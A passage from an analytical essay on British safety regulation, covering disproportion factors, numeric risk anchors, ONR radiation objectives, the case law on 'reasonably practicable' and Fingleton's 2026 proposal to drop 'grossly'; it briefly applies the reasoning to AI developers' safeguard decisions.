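Martin Goose, a specialist at HSE, tried to turn the choice of factor into a procedure. Goose (2006), in *Gross disproportion, step by step*, a paper for a symposium of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, starts with a list of the accidents that could happen at a site, how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. From this list he takes three measurements:

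- "How bad?" is the average number of deaths per accident.
- "How risky?" is the expected number of deaths per year.
- "How variable?" is the number of deaths in the worst accident divided by the average.

In the simplest of Goose's three schemes, each of three measurements scores 1, 2 or 3. The average number of deaths per accident scores 2 above 10 and 3 above 100, and the variability ratio has the same thresholds. Expected deaths per year score 2 above 0.0001 and 3 above 0.001. Goose multiplies the three scores together and adds 3, so the factor always lies between 4 and 30.

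One of his examples is a site with two 80-tonne chlorine tanks. The average accident there would kill 2.5 people, which scores 1. The site's expected toll is 0.0066 deaths a year, which scores 3. The worst accident would kill 4,515 people, about 1,800 times the average, which also scores 3. The factor is therefore 1 × 3 × 3 + 3 = 12.

Whole-number scores make the factor jump whenever a measurement crosses a boundary, so Goose also tried smoother versions. He prefers one that uses base-10 logarithms, with a minimum score of 1, so an average of 100 deaths scores 2 and an average of 1,000 scores 3. For expected deaths, he multiplies by 100,000 before taking the logarithm. This version gives the chlorine site a factor of 12.2. A third version, which multiplies each logarithm by four thirds, gives 19.3.

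The disproportion factor depends on which part of a site the analyst assesses. The whole-number scheme gives a factor of 21 for the two chlorine tanks alone and 12 for the entire site, because the rest of the site has frequent accidents that kill few people, which lower the average. The preferred version instead gives the tanks a lower factor than the site, 10.3 compared with 12.2. The judges in *Edwards* had a similar difficulty when they disagreed about whether to consider one road or every mine in the country.

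Disproportion factors also depend on the analyst's estimates. If an analyst halves the average number of deaths in a tank accident, from 19.8 to 9.9, and leaves the worst case unchanged, the whole-number factor drops from 21 to 12, while the preferred one drops only from 10.3 to 8.6. If tank accidents are instead ten times rarer than the analyst thought, the preferred factor falls from 10.3 to 7.3. But the benefit of preventing the accidents also falls tenfold, so the most the owner might have to spend drops by a factor of about 14. Most of that drop comes from the lower accident frequency, not the smaller disproportion factor.

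Goose's preferred method gives a much lower factor for HSE's explosion than HSE used. Twenty deaths score 1.3, the expected 0.0002 deaths a year also score 1.3, and variability scores 1 because there is only one possible outcome. The factor is 1.3 × 1.3 × 1 + 3, or about 4.7. His whole-number scheme gives 7. The table shows how much the company might have to spend to prevent the explosion, depending on whose factor it uses.

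| Basis for the factor | Factor | Maximum spending on a benefit of £9,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B submission, if the victims are workers | 3 | £28,000 |
| Goose's preferred method | 4.7 | £44,000 |
| Bowles's line, at 1 in 100,000 a year | 6.5 | £60,000 |
| HSE's checklist | 10 | £93,000 |
| Rushton's usual maximum | 30 | £279,000 |

### Evidence and convention

Much of the calculation rests on some kind of evidence, but the disproportion factor does not. Companies can get quotations for equipment, economists can ask people what they would pay for safety, and engineers can estimate accident rates from records of failures, although these are little help with the rarest accidents. For the factor, Goose doesn't claim "any underlying scientific truth" in his schemes. He scaled down his preferred version so that fewer results would exceed 10, in line with what HSE had already published. Because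 he adjusted his method to fit HSE's range, it can't confirm that the range is right.

The similarity between sectors is also weak evidence, because UKOPA follows HSE's approach and Bowles got his figures from an HSE contact. In 1994 the oil company BP published its own limits, which Rushton cites and BP has since revised. BP considered a measure worthwhile if it cost less than $1 million per life saved and not worthwhile above $10 million, except in extraordinary circumstances. This range is also tenfold, but people may again have chosen ten because it is a convenient round number.

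A conventional factor can still be useful if it stands in for harms that the calculation omits, such as the effect of a nuclear accident on a country's energy policy. Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016), in *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, a study for the nuclear regulator, ONR, accept that analysts should allow for such effects. But they warn that a multiplier risks appearing arbitrary, and would prefer transparent judgements about each case. Although nuclear guidance implies factors of 2 to 10, they found that ONR very rarely expresses costs and benefits in money, and that few people in the field understood the factors. In their interviews, they found only one factor in use, a factor of 10, apparently chosen because the hazard was large.

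In most cases the exact factor makes no difference. Bowles estimated the cost per life saved for improvements at about 400 dams, and the results ran from zero to more than US$10 trillion. Rushton reported that the calculation supports perhaps one in ten of the plausible safety measures that companies consider. Choosing a factor of 10 instead of 3 changes the decision only for measures that cost between 3 and 10 times their benefit, and when costs vary this widely, few are likely to fall in that range. Bowles's dam repair does, so the choice of factor decides whether the people living below the dam get the extra protection.

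## Does the test avoid the need for a numeric anchor?

A numeric anchor is a number that someone fixes in advance and uses to decide how much risk to accept, such as a maximum yearly probability of death. British safety law mostly doesn't use one, because a dutyholder who has taken every reasonably practicable measure has usually complied, whatever risk remains. But anyone who has to calculate which measures are reasonably practicable needs other fixed numbers, chiefly the value of preventing a fatality and the disproportion factor. Together these determine how much a dutyholder must be prepared to spend on a given reduction in risk.

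### Deciding without a figure

The law supports the view that the test needs no numeric anchor. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), by the nuclear regulator ONR, points out that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable. Those categories are policy, and ONR uses them to decide where to direct its inspectors. The main exceptions are certain radiation dose limits, which regulations make binding. In *Edwards*, the Court of Appeal found against the Coal Board without any estimate of how likely the road was to collapse.

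Many safety rules rank precautions. Under the regulations on hazardous substances, as HSE described them in 2001, an employer must first try to avoid a dangerous substance, for example by using a safer one. If that is not reasonably practicable, the employer must contain the substance or extract it from the air. The employer may rely on protective equipment only if neither of these steps is reasonably practicable. An inspector does not need to know how many workers the substance would otherwise kill to check whether the employer has skipped a step.

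ONR ranks nuclear precautions in a similar way. It prefers avoiding a hazard to coping with it, and automatic protection to a system that someone has to switch on. If a plant clearly satisfies the relevant engineering principle, ONR treats the risk on that point as equivalent to a broadly acceptable one. It has no numerical criterion for this judgement.

Fingleton found that even nuclear companies, which have detailed models of how likely accidents are, rarely compare the cost of a safety measure with how much it would reduce the risk, though they widely estimate the reduction. A large majority of their arguments that a risk is ALARP are qualitative. He regards this as a weakness that can lead to disproportionate decisions, and wants companies to use cost-benefit analysis more. But his finding also shows that a demanding safety regime can operate for decades with very little explicit weighing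 of money against risk.

For some dangers, ONR does not try to estimate a probability. A saboteur is an "intelligent adversary" who plans around the defences, so ONR judges security by how the government views the threat, how attractive and vulnerable the targets are, and what an attack could do. A developer trying to stop criminals from misusing an AI model faces the same kind of opponent. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the three regions of the tolerability framework apply to risks whether or not anyone can quantify them.

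Good practice can therefore replace a number in an individual case, although it sometimes contains one. In 2001 Britain had "maximum exposure limits" for substances that might cause cancer or asthma and had no identifiable safe level. The authorities set each limit at the concentration that was reasonably practicable to achieve in the kind of work where control was hardest. They derived the number from the relative test instead of using it as an anchor, but employers still had to keep concentrations below a fixed ceiling.

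### Where the numbers return

The British system uses fixed numbers for the tolerability limit, the broadly acceptable level, the value of preventing a fatality and the disproportion factor. None of them follows from the words "reasonably practicable". HSE set the broadly acceptable level at one in a million because that is extremely small compared with the yearly risk of death people already face, which averages about 1 in 100 over a lifetime. It took its value of preventing a fatality from the transport department's appraisals of new roads. The disproportion factors go back to HSE's own evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry.

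HSE also has a limit for societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people. It regards an accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a political decision about what people would put up with. HSE turned that decision about one place into a guideline for others, but warned that it might not suit different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports ground.

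HSE does not always follow its own numbers. In the mid to late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still enforced the gas safety rules firmly, because some landlords were endangering tenants to save the cost of simple checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license commercial providers of certain adventure activities, although the past death rate was low. A defender of the British system could fairly say that a number officials set aside so readily isn't an anchor. But these examples are as hard to reconcile with a purely relative test as with a fixed limit, because officials acted in response to public concern and not because they had weighed the cost of a measure against the risk.

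ONR uses a fixed number to decide at least one question. Its policy is that a nuclear site licence holder remains responsible for the site until the remaining radioactivity, above the natural background, gives the most exposed person a yearly chance of death below one in a million.

### How one in a million became 0.02 millisieverts

The same figure produced a target for the radiation that a nuclear site may give its neighbours. ONR combined it with the standard assumption that the chance of eventually dying of cancer rises in proportion to dose, by 5% for each sievert (1,000 millisieverts):

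0.000001 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, per year

ONR made this its "Basic Safety Objective" for anyone outside the site, which means that inspectors do not normally press for further reductions below it. The same arithmetic gives the risk that corresponds to other doses:

| Yearly dose | What it represents | Added chance of eventually dying of cancer, for each year of exposure |
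|---|---|---|
| 0.02 mSv | ONR's existing objective for the public | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 mSv | ONR's proposed replacement | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.3 mSv | The most that radiation protection bodies recommend planning for from one source | 1 in 67,000 |
| 1 mSv | Legal limit for the public | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2.7 mSv | Average exposure in the UK | 1 in 7,400 |

Almost all of the average exposure comes from natural sources and medicine. On these assumptions, it carries a higher risk than HSE's 1 in 10,000 limit would let a factory impose on the public. That limit covers only risks that work activities impose on people, but the comparison shows how small the objective is. Fingleton considers 0.02 millisieverts far too cautious and points out that operators in Canada and Japan typically plan for between 0.1 and 0.3.

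ONR has never said that companies must meet the objective. A company may lawfully stop above 0.02 if getting down to that level is not reasonably practicable, but it must go lower if doing so is reasonably practicable. ONR tells inspectors that companies have no obligation to use its numerical targets. But in the same guidance, it also tells them to assess the plant against those targets, or equivalent ones, even when the company has taken another approach.

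The *Nuclear Regulatory Review* found that both companies and regulators had come to treat the objectives as real targets. Fingleton blames this partly on their name and partly on ONR's statement that they "reflect modern standards and expectations". He drew on submissions and workshops, so his finding is better evidence of how people in the industry regard the figures than of how much money the figures have led them to spend. His account is still plausible, because a company that has to persuade an inspector will find it easier to point to a number than to argue that it has done enough.

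In July 2026, ONR proposed renaming the objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" and stated that they "are not targets for dutyholders" (ONR 2026). Under the proposal, inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets them. ONR also proposed raising the figure for people outside the site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. It based the new figure on the doses that people near nuclear sites might receive, how accurately those doses can be measured, and the performance of existing and modern designs, rather than on an acceptable chance of death. The implied risk is five times HSE's broadly acceptable level. The proposal in effect replaces a number based on risk with one based on practicality, but ONR still needed a number to tell inspectors when to stop seeking improvements.

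Fingleton would also keep the numbers, but he wants ministers to set them because deciding which risks are tolerable is a judgement about what society values. He considered a "safe harbour", a fixed dose at which any risk would automatically count as ALARP, but settled on a slightly weaker option. This was a government direction that regulators should treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. The regulator would then normally presume that a company below that level had done enough, so the lower number would become much more like an anchor.

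The government accepted all of Fingleton's recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). At the end of September, Wangmo reported that the government's clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days late. ONR intends to update its framework once it has the findings of a government expert panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk.

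### When to stop reducing a risk

Even where nobody sets a target, the duty leads to different levels of safety in different places. Suppose two chemical plants each have an expected 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century. If the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million and the disproportion factor is 3, each owner must pay for any measure that costs up to £6 million per death averted.

The first plant can halve its risk for £20,000 a year. That would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, at £4 million per death prevented, so the owner must do it. The second plant has an awkward layout, and halving its risk would cost £100,000 a year, or £20 million per death prevented, so its owner may refuse. The second plant is then twice as dangerous as the first, although both comply with the law.

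The test sets a stopping rule. In this case, the owner keeps reducing the risk until the next measure would cost more than £6 million per death averted. The remaining risk depends on how expensive improvements are at that plant. Similarly, under a carbon tax, the government sets the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the number of tonnes emitted depends on how cheaply companies can cut their emissions.

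Economists have a good reason to like this. A limit of 0.005 deaths a year would force the second owner to spend £100,000 a year on preventing 0.005 deaths. The same money spent on measures as cheap as the first plant's would prevent 0.025 deaths, five times as many. But the second owner has no duty to spend the money on safety elsewhere and can keep it. HSE says it cannot consider whether a railway operator's money would do more good in the National Health Service, because that is a question for the government. The second plant's neighbours might also object to facing twice the danger merely because their plant costs more to improve.

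The stopping rule also doesn't depend on how the risk is spread. An expected 0.01 deaths a year could mean that 10,000 neighbours each have a one in a million chance of dying, or that ten neighbours each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is ten times HSE's limit for the public. It could also mean a 1 in 5,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people, which is at the Canvey Island limit. If the factor stays at 3, the owner's calculation is the same in all three cases. HSE would raise the factor for the more worrying ones, but then somebody has to choose by how much.

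Each owner also needs an estimate of the risk. This estimate is not an anchor, because evidence can correct it, whereas an anchor is a choice. The test is still sensitive to errors in the estimate. At £6 million per death, the first owner has to spend £20,000 only if the plant would otherwise cause more than about 0.0067 deaths a year. If the true figure is 0.005 rather than 0.01, the owner can refuse to spend the money. For the second plant, the break-even point is about 0.033 deaths a year.

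This limits how much the test can help an AI developer that knows a safeguard would halve some danger but doesn't know how large the danger is. Suppose the danger is an event that would kill 1,000 people, and competent analysts put its yearly chance anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. At £6 million per death, whichever analyst is right, the developer must adopt the safeguard if it costs less than £3,000 a year and can refuse it if it costs more than £30 million a year. At any price in between, the answer depends on which estimate the developer believes. The test is still more helpful than a limit of 1 in 10,000, which the developer could not use to decide whether to adopt even the cheapest safeguard.

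### Can a relative test forbid an activity?

A purely relative test can forbid an activity if stopping is one of the options the dutyholder must consider. Critics sometimes say such a test can never forbid anything, which is true if the dutyholder considers only ways to make the activity safer. Stopping the activity also removes the risk, and the cost of stopping is the benefit people lose. Suppose a site is worth £1 million a year to society and kills one person a year on average. Closing it would cost £1 million per death averted, well below £6 million, so the relative test would require the owner to close it.

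Regulators have occasionally reasoned in roughly this way. Fingleton notes that they have used the word "trouble" in Asquith's formula when judging whether a nuclear plant should continue to operate. HSE's framework also requires HSE to consider a ban when the benefits of an activity cannot justify the risks. So a relative test can forbid some activities, as long as stopping the activity counts as one of the measures.

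The test cannot forbid a sufficiently valuable activity. At the same £6 million per death, an industry worth £1 billion a year could kill about 166 people a year before the test required it to close. HSE believes that society rejects some risks outright, including some where the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood". Anyone who agrees needs a limit as well as the test, though it could ban a type of harm without stating a probability.

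International radiation protection addresses the problem with three separate principles. A practice that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm (justification). Doses must be as low as reasonably achievable, which ONR treats as broadly equivalent to ALARP. Nobody's dose may exceed a fixed limit. The relative duty covers only the second principle. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, likewise requires the highest level of safety that is reasonably practicable, and separately requires that no individual bear an unacceptable risk of harm.

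Britain may soon drop one of these checks for some reactors. Fingleton recommended ending the separate justification process for new light-water reactors, a standard design of power reactor, because other stages of approval already serve its purpose. Stirling and Johnstone complain in Policy Brief that the government's reforms never compare nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. If they are right, the duty to reduce risk won't provide that comparison, because a company that applies it weighs precautions at the plant it wants to build and does not have to consider whether the country should build wind farms instead.

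Upper limits do not always forbid activities either. Some of ONR's limits are legal dose limits, which a company must obey. ONR may let a plant keep running above its other limits if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term, and has a clear plan to bring it down. ONR recognises that closing some facilities would not help, since a store full of radioactive waste is just as dangerous after the staff stop work. Reasonable practicability still determines what the operator of such a store must do, even though the risk is above the limit.

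### Does the test remove inconsistency between regulators?

Fixed limits differ from one field to another, and HSE has defended this on the ground that people accept some risks more readily than others. A relative test seems to offer a way out. Every regulator could apply the same duty, and levels of risk would then differ only because improvements cost more in some places than in others. For this to work, however, the regulators would all have to use the same price per death averted. The official values and factors in use in Britain and Ireland imply quite different prices:

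| Basis | Value of preventing a fatality | Factor | Price per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis with HSE's current value | £2.26 million | 1 | £2.3 million |
| HSE's value with its Sizewell B factor for workers | £2.26 million | 3 | £6.8 million |
| HSE's value with its Sizewell B factor for high risks to the public | £2.26 million | 10 | £22.6 million |
| UKOPA's advice to pipeline operators | £2.5 million | 10 | £25 million |
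| Irish energy regulator's minimum | €3.1 million | 2 | €6.2 million |

If a measure costs £15 million per death averted, a pipeline operator that follows UKOPA's guide has to adopt it, while an employer who uses the factor for workers can refuse. Part of this difference may be justified, because people at high risk have a stronger claim to protection than people at low risk. But the factors rest on convention, so regulators cannot show that the differences between them are the right size, and the inconsistency that was in the limit is now in the factor.

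The value placed on a life has also changed. Jones-Lee and Spackman cite a British estimate that put the cost of a road death in 1970 at £16,750, or £187,100 in 2011 prices. HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million was more than five times as high, even before adjusting for later inflation. Much of the increase reflects a change of method. The older estimate added a sum for pain and grief to the value of lost output, instead of starting from what people would pay for safety. With a value of £187,100 and a factor of 3, neither owner in the two-plant example would have to do anything, because the test would require spending only up to about £560,000 per death averted.

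Analysts also carry values from one field to another. Ale and co-authors warn that people often use a precedent from an area such as health care to justify decisions about dams, nuclear plants or transport. People at risk from a dam may not accept the same trade-off as hospital patients, even if the borrowed number makes the decision look consistent.

A deeper problem is that the relative duty is inconsistent with how governments usually judge spending. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, try to resolve what they call an apparent conflict between the two. Conventional cost-benefit analysis rejects any safety measure that costs more than its benefits are worth, whereas some regulators interpret ALARP as requiring many such measures. In the example, the first plant's improvement costs £4 million per death averted when a life is valued at £2 million. An economist applying the ordinary rule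 would reject the improvement and a safety inspector would require it, although they agree about the danger, the cost and the value of a life.

Dropping the disproportion factor is one way to remove the conflict. The philosopher Wolff notes that it is controversial whether the gross disproportion test still applies, but that companies should in any case adopt a measure that costs less than the official value of the lives it would save. Without the factor, there would be one number to argue about instead of two. The calculation would still need a numeric anchor, because the value of preventing a fatality would decide every case the calculation settled.

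HSE responds to such worries by saying that the calculation does not settle the matter on its own. It expects that the amount spent per death averted will often differ from the official value, because other considerations affect the decision. This makes a mistaken value or factor less harmful, but it also gives inspectors more room to reach different decisions.

The relative test has the advantage of letting people compare different industries in the same unit. It is hard to tell whether an aviation limit per flight-hour is stricter than a chemical limit per person per year, but £25 million per death averted is clearly more than £6.8 million. This helps only when somebody has worked out the ratio. In the nuclear industry most arguments are qualitative, so two inspectors could require very different spending per life saved without either knowing it.

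## Must the cost be grossly greater, or only greater?

The better valve for the chemical store might cost £3,000 a year and provide £2,500 worth of safety. The owner may refuse to fit it if the cost only has to exceed the benefit, but almost certainly has to fit it if the cost must be grossly greater. British inspectors took the word "gross" from Lord Justice Asquith's judgment in *Edwards*. It does not appear in the 1974 Act's duty, and lawyers disagree about whether later courts have kept it.

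### The courts after *Edwards*

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered "reasonably practicable" in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954). A rare and hidden fault in the rock had brought down part of the roof of a gypsum mine and killed a miner. Unlike the Coal Board, his employers won. They could have propped the roof, but the danger was very rare, and props would have involved considerable trouble and expense without giving complete protection. Lord Reid said that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless "in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". He added that courts should not lightly call a precaution unreasonable when men's lives may be at stake. Lord Oaksey asked whether the time, trouble and expense were disproportionate to the risk. Neither test includes the word "grossly", although Lord Reid's warning also favours taking precautions.

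The European Commission later challenged the British wording as too lenient. An EU directive of 1989 made employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and let countries relax that responsibility only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission read this as making employers liable for any other harm, whatever prevention would have cost. Britain replied that an employer could escape liability only by proving a gross disproportion between the risk and the sacrifice. The European Court of Justice dismissed the challenge in 2007 (case C-127/05). It held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown the British wording to be inadequate. The court did not rule on how far cost must exceed risk.

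The word "gross" came into question four years later, in the UK Supreme Court case *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011). The case concerned knitting factory workers who had spent years in noise of 85 to 90 decibels, including Mrs Baker, who had lost some of her hearing. An official code of practice from 1972 recommended a limit of 90 decibels, and the Factories Act 1961 required workplaces to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal found for Mrs Baker. According to Old Square Chambers, a set of barristers, Lady Justice Smith held that a precaution could be reasonably practicable even if the sacrifice was disproportionate to the risk.

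The Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. In the lead judgment, Lord Mance called the stricter test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" and said that the employer simply has to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable (quoted in Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*).

### Does Lord Mance's remark bind?

Fingleton reports that people disagree about whether the remark is binding. English courts must follow the reasoning on which a higher court's decision rests, but they may depart from a judge's passing comments. So whether the remark is binding depends on whether the employers would have won without it.

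They probably would have. The majority thought that an average employer could rely on the official code until the late 1980s, and the price of ear protectors did not decide any of the claims. The two dissenting judges, who thought the employers should have acted sooner, said that ear protection would have reduced the risk at "not inordinate cost". The UK Supreme Court's official summary sets out the court's decision on the statutory duty but does not mention the "gloss".

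The counterargument is that the court did have to interpret "reasonably practicable". It concluded that, in this respect, the statute was no stricter than the ordinary law of negligence, which balances risk against precautions and has no general rule of gross disproportion. Lord Saville agreed with Lord Mance's judgment, and Lord Dyson concurred. *Back to the future?* (Cetnik and Keen, 2011) suggested soon afterwards that the decision might affect how courts interpret statutes more widely.

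The remark looks more like a passing comment than a ruling. But it comes from the Supreme Court, which is free to overrule *Edwards*, a Court of Appeal decision. HSE still uses gross disproportion in its guidance. If a company were prosecuted for refusing a measure that cost twice its benefit, neither side could be sure of winning.

Australia put the phrase into statute. Section 18 of its model Work Health and Safety Act, which most of the country has adopted since 2011, lists what an employer must weigh: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the employer knows or ought to know, and which controls are available and suitable. Cost comes last, "including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk". This wording makes gross disproportion a factor, but does not quite rule out rejecting a control because its cost is merely disproportionate. Victoria, which kept its own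 law, lists cost without the phrase. In arguing for reform, Fingleton says that gross disproportion "is not used internationally" and that Britain is an outlier. The Australian statute, New Zealand's similar one and the Irish energy regulator's rules show that this is too strong, though he is right that international radiation protection bodies do not use the term.

### Why weight safety above its price?

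One common reason for requiring gross disproportion is that the estimates are uncertain. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 a year, but the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 2,000, or five times the analyst's figure. A disproportion factor of 5 would correct for that. But an analyst who had already used the average would not need this correction, and one who had already made cautious assumptions, as nuclear analysts often do, would be adding caution twice.

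The company's own interest is a better reason to distrust the figures. The company usually estimates both the cost and the benefit, and it saves money if the measure looks not worth its cost. If it overstates the cost by half and understates the benefit by half, a measure worth exactly what it costs will appear to cost three times its benefit. A regulator with few staff may find it easier to demand a wide margin than to check every figure.

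Another reason for requiring gross disproportion is that the owner profits from a risk that falls on the neighbours. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a pound of the owner's money the same weight as a pound's worth of safety for a neighbour. A factor of 3 gives the owner's money a third of that weight. This fits HSE's Sizewell B figures, which used a larger factor for members of the public facing high risks than for workers, who receive wages. The argument is weaker when the people at risk also pay for the precautions. Fingleton points out that excessive nuclear safety costs raise prices for consumers and cost taxpayers money, and many of a power station's neighbours are both.

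The burden of proof is separate from the factor, though people sometimes also defend the factor by arguing that a company that has to justify leaving out a safeguard should need more than a narrow majority of the evidence. The factor determines what must be proved, whoever has the burden of proving it. Parliament could keep the burden on the employer and still let the employer win by proving that a measure costs slightly more than it is worth, as Lord Mance's reading does.

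None of these reasons justifies giving safety extra weight when the estimates are sound and honest. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), the American legal philosopher Gregory Keating offers one that does. He defends American laws that require companies to reduce some serious risks as far as is "feasible", even when the costs exceed the benefits. He argues that death and devastating injury differ in kind from financial loss because they destroy a person's ability to pursue any aims, and no later payment can make up for them. A precaution, by contrast, usually costs each person a small amount of money, which leaves their life much as it was.

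Suppose a worker has a 1 in 200 chance of being killed, and removing the danger would add £10 to each of 5,000 customers' bills. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £10,000 and the cost is £50,000, so an economist would reject the measure. Keating's approach compares the people one at a time instead of adding up their losses. No customer's complaint about losing £10 comes close to the worker's complaint about the danger.

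Keating's argument is strongest for large risks to identifiable people. If 5,000 neighbours each faced a one in a million chance of death, each neighbour's complaint would also be small, and comparing people one at a time would no longer clearly favour the precaution. Keating accordingly limits the demanding feasibility standard to significant risks. HSE's sliding scale is similarly stricter for larger risks, with a factor of 10 near the tolerability limit and about 1 near the broadly acceptable level. But the feasibility standard requires precautions until more would threaten the industry's survival, while HSE compares cost with benefit. So Keating gives a reason to require precautions that cost more than their benefit, but he does not support any particular multiple.

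### The lives that the money could save elsewhere

Economists object that money spent on safety beyond the point where costs equal benefits could usually save more lives elsewhere. Tammy Tengs and John Graham (1996) studied 185 life-saving measures in the United States that together cost about $21 billion a year and prevented about 57,000 deaths. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective of these measures could have prevented about 60,000 more. The money was wasted because the cost per life saved varied vastly between measures, and a disproportion factor that varies from case to case also allows this.

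At HSE's current values and a factor of 10, a British company must spend up to £22.6 million to prevent one death. Karl Claxton and colleagues (2015) estimated that the National Health Service (NHS) gained one year of healthy life for about every £13,000 of extra spending. On that estimate, £22.6 million spent by the NHS would add roughly 1,700 healthy years, while preventing the death of a 40-year-old might save 40.

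A company that followed this comparison strictly would have to refuse many measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because even at parity, £2.26 million would buy about 170 healthy years in the health service. When a company refuses a safeguard, the money it saves goes to shareholders, customers or taxpayers rather than hospitals, and the person at risk gets nothing. The comparison is strongest when one organisation pays for everything, as the government does for defence and nuclear decommissioning. Fingleton notes that each company must reduce only the risks it controls, so slow safety work at a dockyard can make submarines at sea less safe without anyone being responsible for the total risk.

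His strongest example is the HS2 railway, which built a £100 million tunnel to protect about 300 bats, or more than £300,000 per bat. By comparison, a £180,000 grant to the Bat Conservation Trust paid for horseshoe bat programmes across the country, including work that protected a colony of more than 1,100. The tunnel followed from habitat law, which is stricter than gross disproportion, so the example shows the cost of ignoring proportion altogether, but not that a factor of 3 or 10 is too high.

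In nuclear power, the objection also concerns deaths from other energy sources. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that electricity from gas in Europe caused about 2.8 deaths per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution, and nuclear power less than 0.1. A station the size of Hinkley Point C should produce about 25 terawatt-hours a year. If extra safety work delayed it by a year and gas filled the gap, then by these figures about 70 more people would die. Modern gas plants may be cleaner, and wind might fill some of the gap. Still, by this estimate, a precaution that prevents 0.01 deaths over the life of the plant would not be worth even a day's delay.

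The usual calculation leaves this out because it counts only the company's own costs, and a disproportion factor above 1 makes the omission worse. The people who breathe polluted air also risk death, so in this case the economists' objection holds even for someone who accepts Keating's argument.

### Recommendation 8

Fingleton proposed to settle the legal question by dropping "grossly". Under recommendation 8 of his review, ministers would make secondary legislation, which does not need a full Act of Parliament, stating that the test is whether a measure is proportionate. Courts and regulators would judge this by six factors:

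- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people who might foreseeably be affected
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from the minister or the regulator
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, either completely or in part

Most of the list would be familiar to an Australian employer. The last factor closely follows the wording of the Compensation Act 2006, which lets English courts consider that factor in negligence cases. The fifth factor is a larger change, because it would formally make government guidance part of the legal test. A minister who thought inspectors too cautious could then influence what companies have to do without changing the law again.

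The proposal does not clearly set the disproportion factor at 1. Decisions should "err on the side of proportionality" while taking the nature of the risk into account, which leaves room for a higher factor where an accident could kill many people. The proposal also gives no method for weighing its six factors against one another. Nail, whose law firm Burges Salmon had proposed much the same test to the taskforce, welcomed the recommendation and expected it to matter well beyond nuclear power. The 1974 Act covers nearly every workplace in the country, so a new definition could also affect building sites and chemical plants.

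Supporters have a good case that the law is unclear. Fingleton wants companies to make greater use of cost-benefit analysis, but they can hardly do so when lawyers cannot agree on what ratio of cost to benefit a company has to prove.

He gives less reason to think that the word "grossly" causes excessive spending. He says the nuclear industry already uses a factor of only 1 near the broadly acceptable level, so dropping the word would change nothing where the risk is tiny. The reactor-design disputes he describes involved measures that he considered grossly disproportionate or that brought almost no benefit, so inspectors and companies could have rejected them under the existing test. Changing the test would matter most for measures that cost a few times their benefit at the more dangerous plants, where the case for extra weight is strongest, and he gives no example of such a measure.

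### What the government has promised and published

*Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's response of 13 March, accepts that the law needs clarifying but does not say that the word "grossly" will be removed. It notes that no statute defines "grossly disproportionate" and promises a definition in legislation to help nuclear employers understand what the phrase means in practice. An annex instead describes the task as clarifying "the legal definition of proportionality", taking Fingleton's suggestions into account. Ministers could therefore keep the gross disproportion test and define it, or replace it.

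They also promised to consult industry and unions in the summer, to finish any changes by the end of 2026, and to maintain the level of protection for workers and the public. That last promise is hard to reconcile with plain proportionality. If the present law requires companies to adopt measures that cost up to ten times their benefit, removing that requirement lowers the protection the law guarantees, even if companies do not respond by doing less. Ministers could keep the promise more easily if they defined gross disproportion without abolishing it. They could also argue that Lord Mance had already stated the law correctly, so a plain proportionality test would not reduce protection.

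A separate expert panel was to report by June on how the nuclear industry should apply the terms "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable". The UK government asked it to consider Fingleton's proposal to presume that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level are ALARP. The panel may not change HSE's general framework, and the government ruled out revising the legal dose limits or the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. The government also plans to let ONR consider growth, climate and national security, which would partly account for the benefits of nuclear power that the usual calculation omits.

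Wangmo reported that the risk definitions were already overdue in September, and no statutory definition of gross disproportion appears to have been published by early December 2026. Regulators have published guidance instead, including ONR's draft safety principles in July and its policy on good practice in September. Neither document can settle what the Act means, so employers still have Asquith's formula, HSE's reading of it and Lord Mance's doubt.

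### The American proposal to drop ALARA

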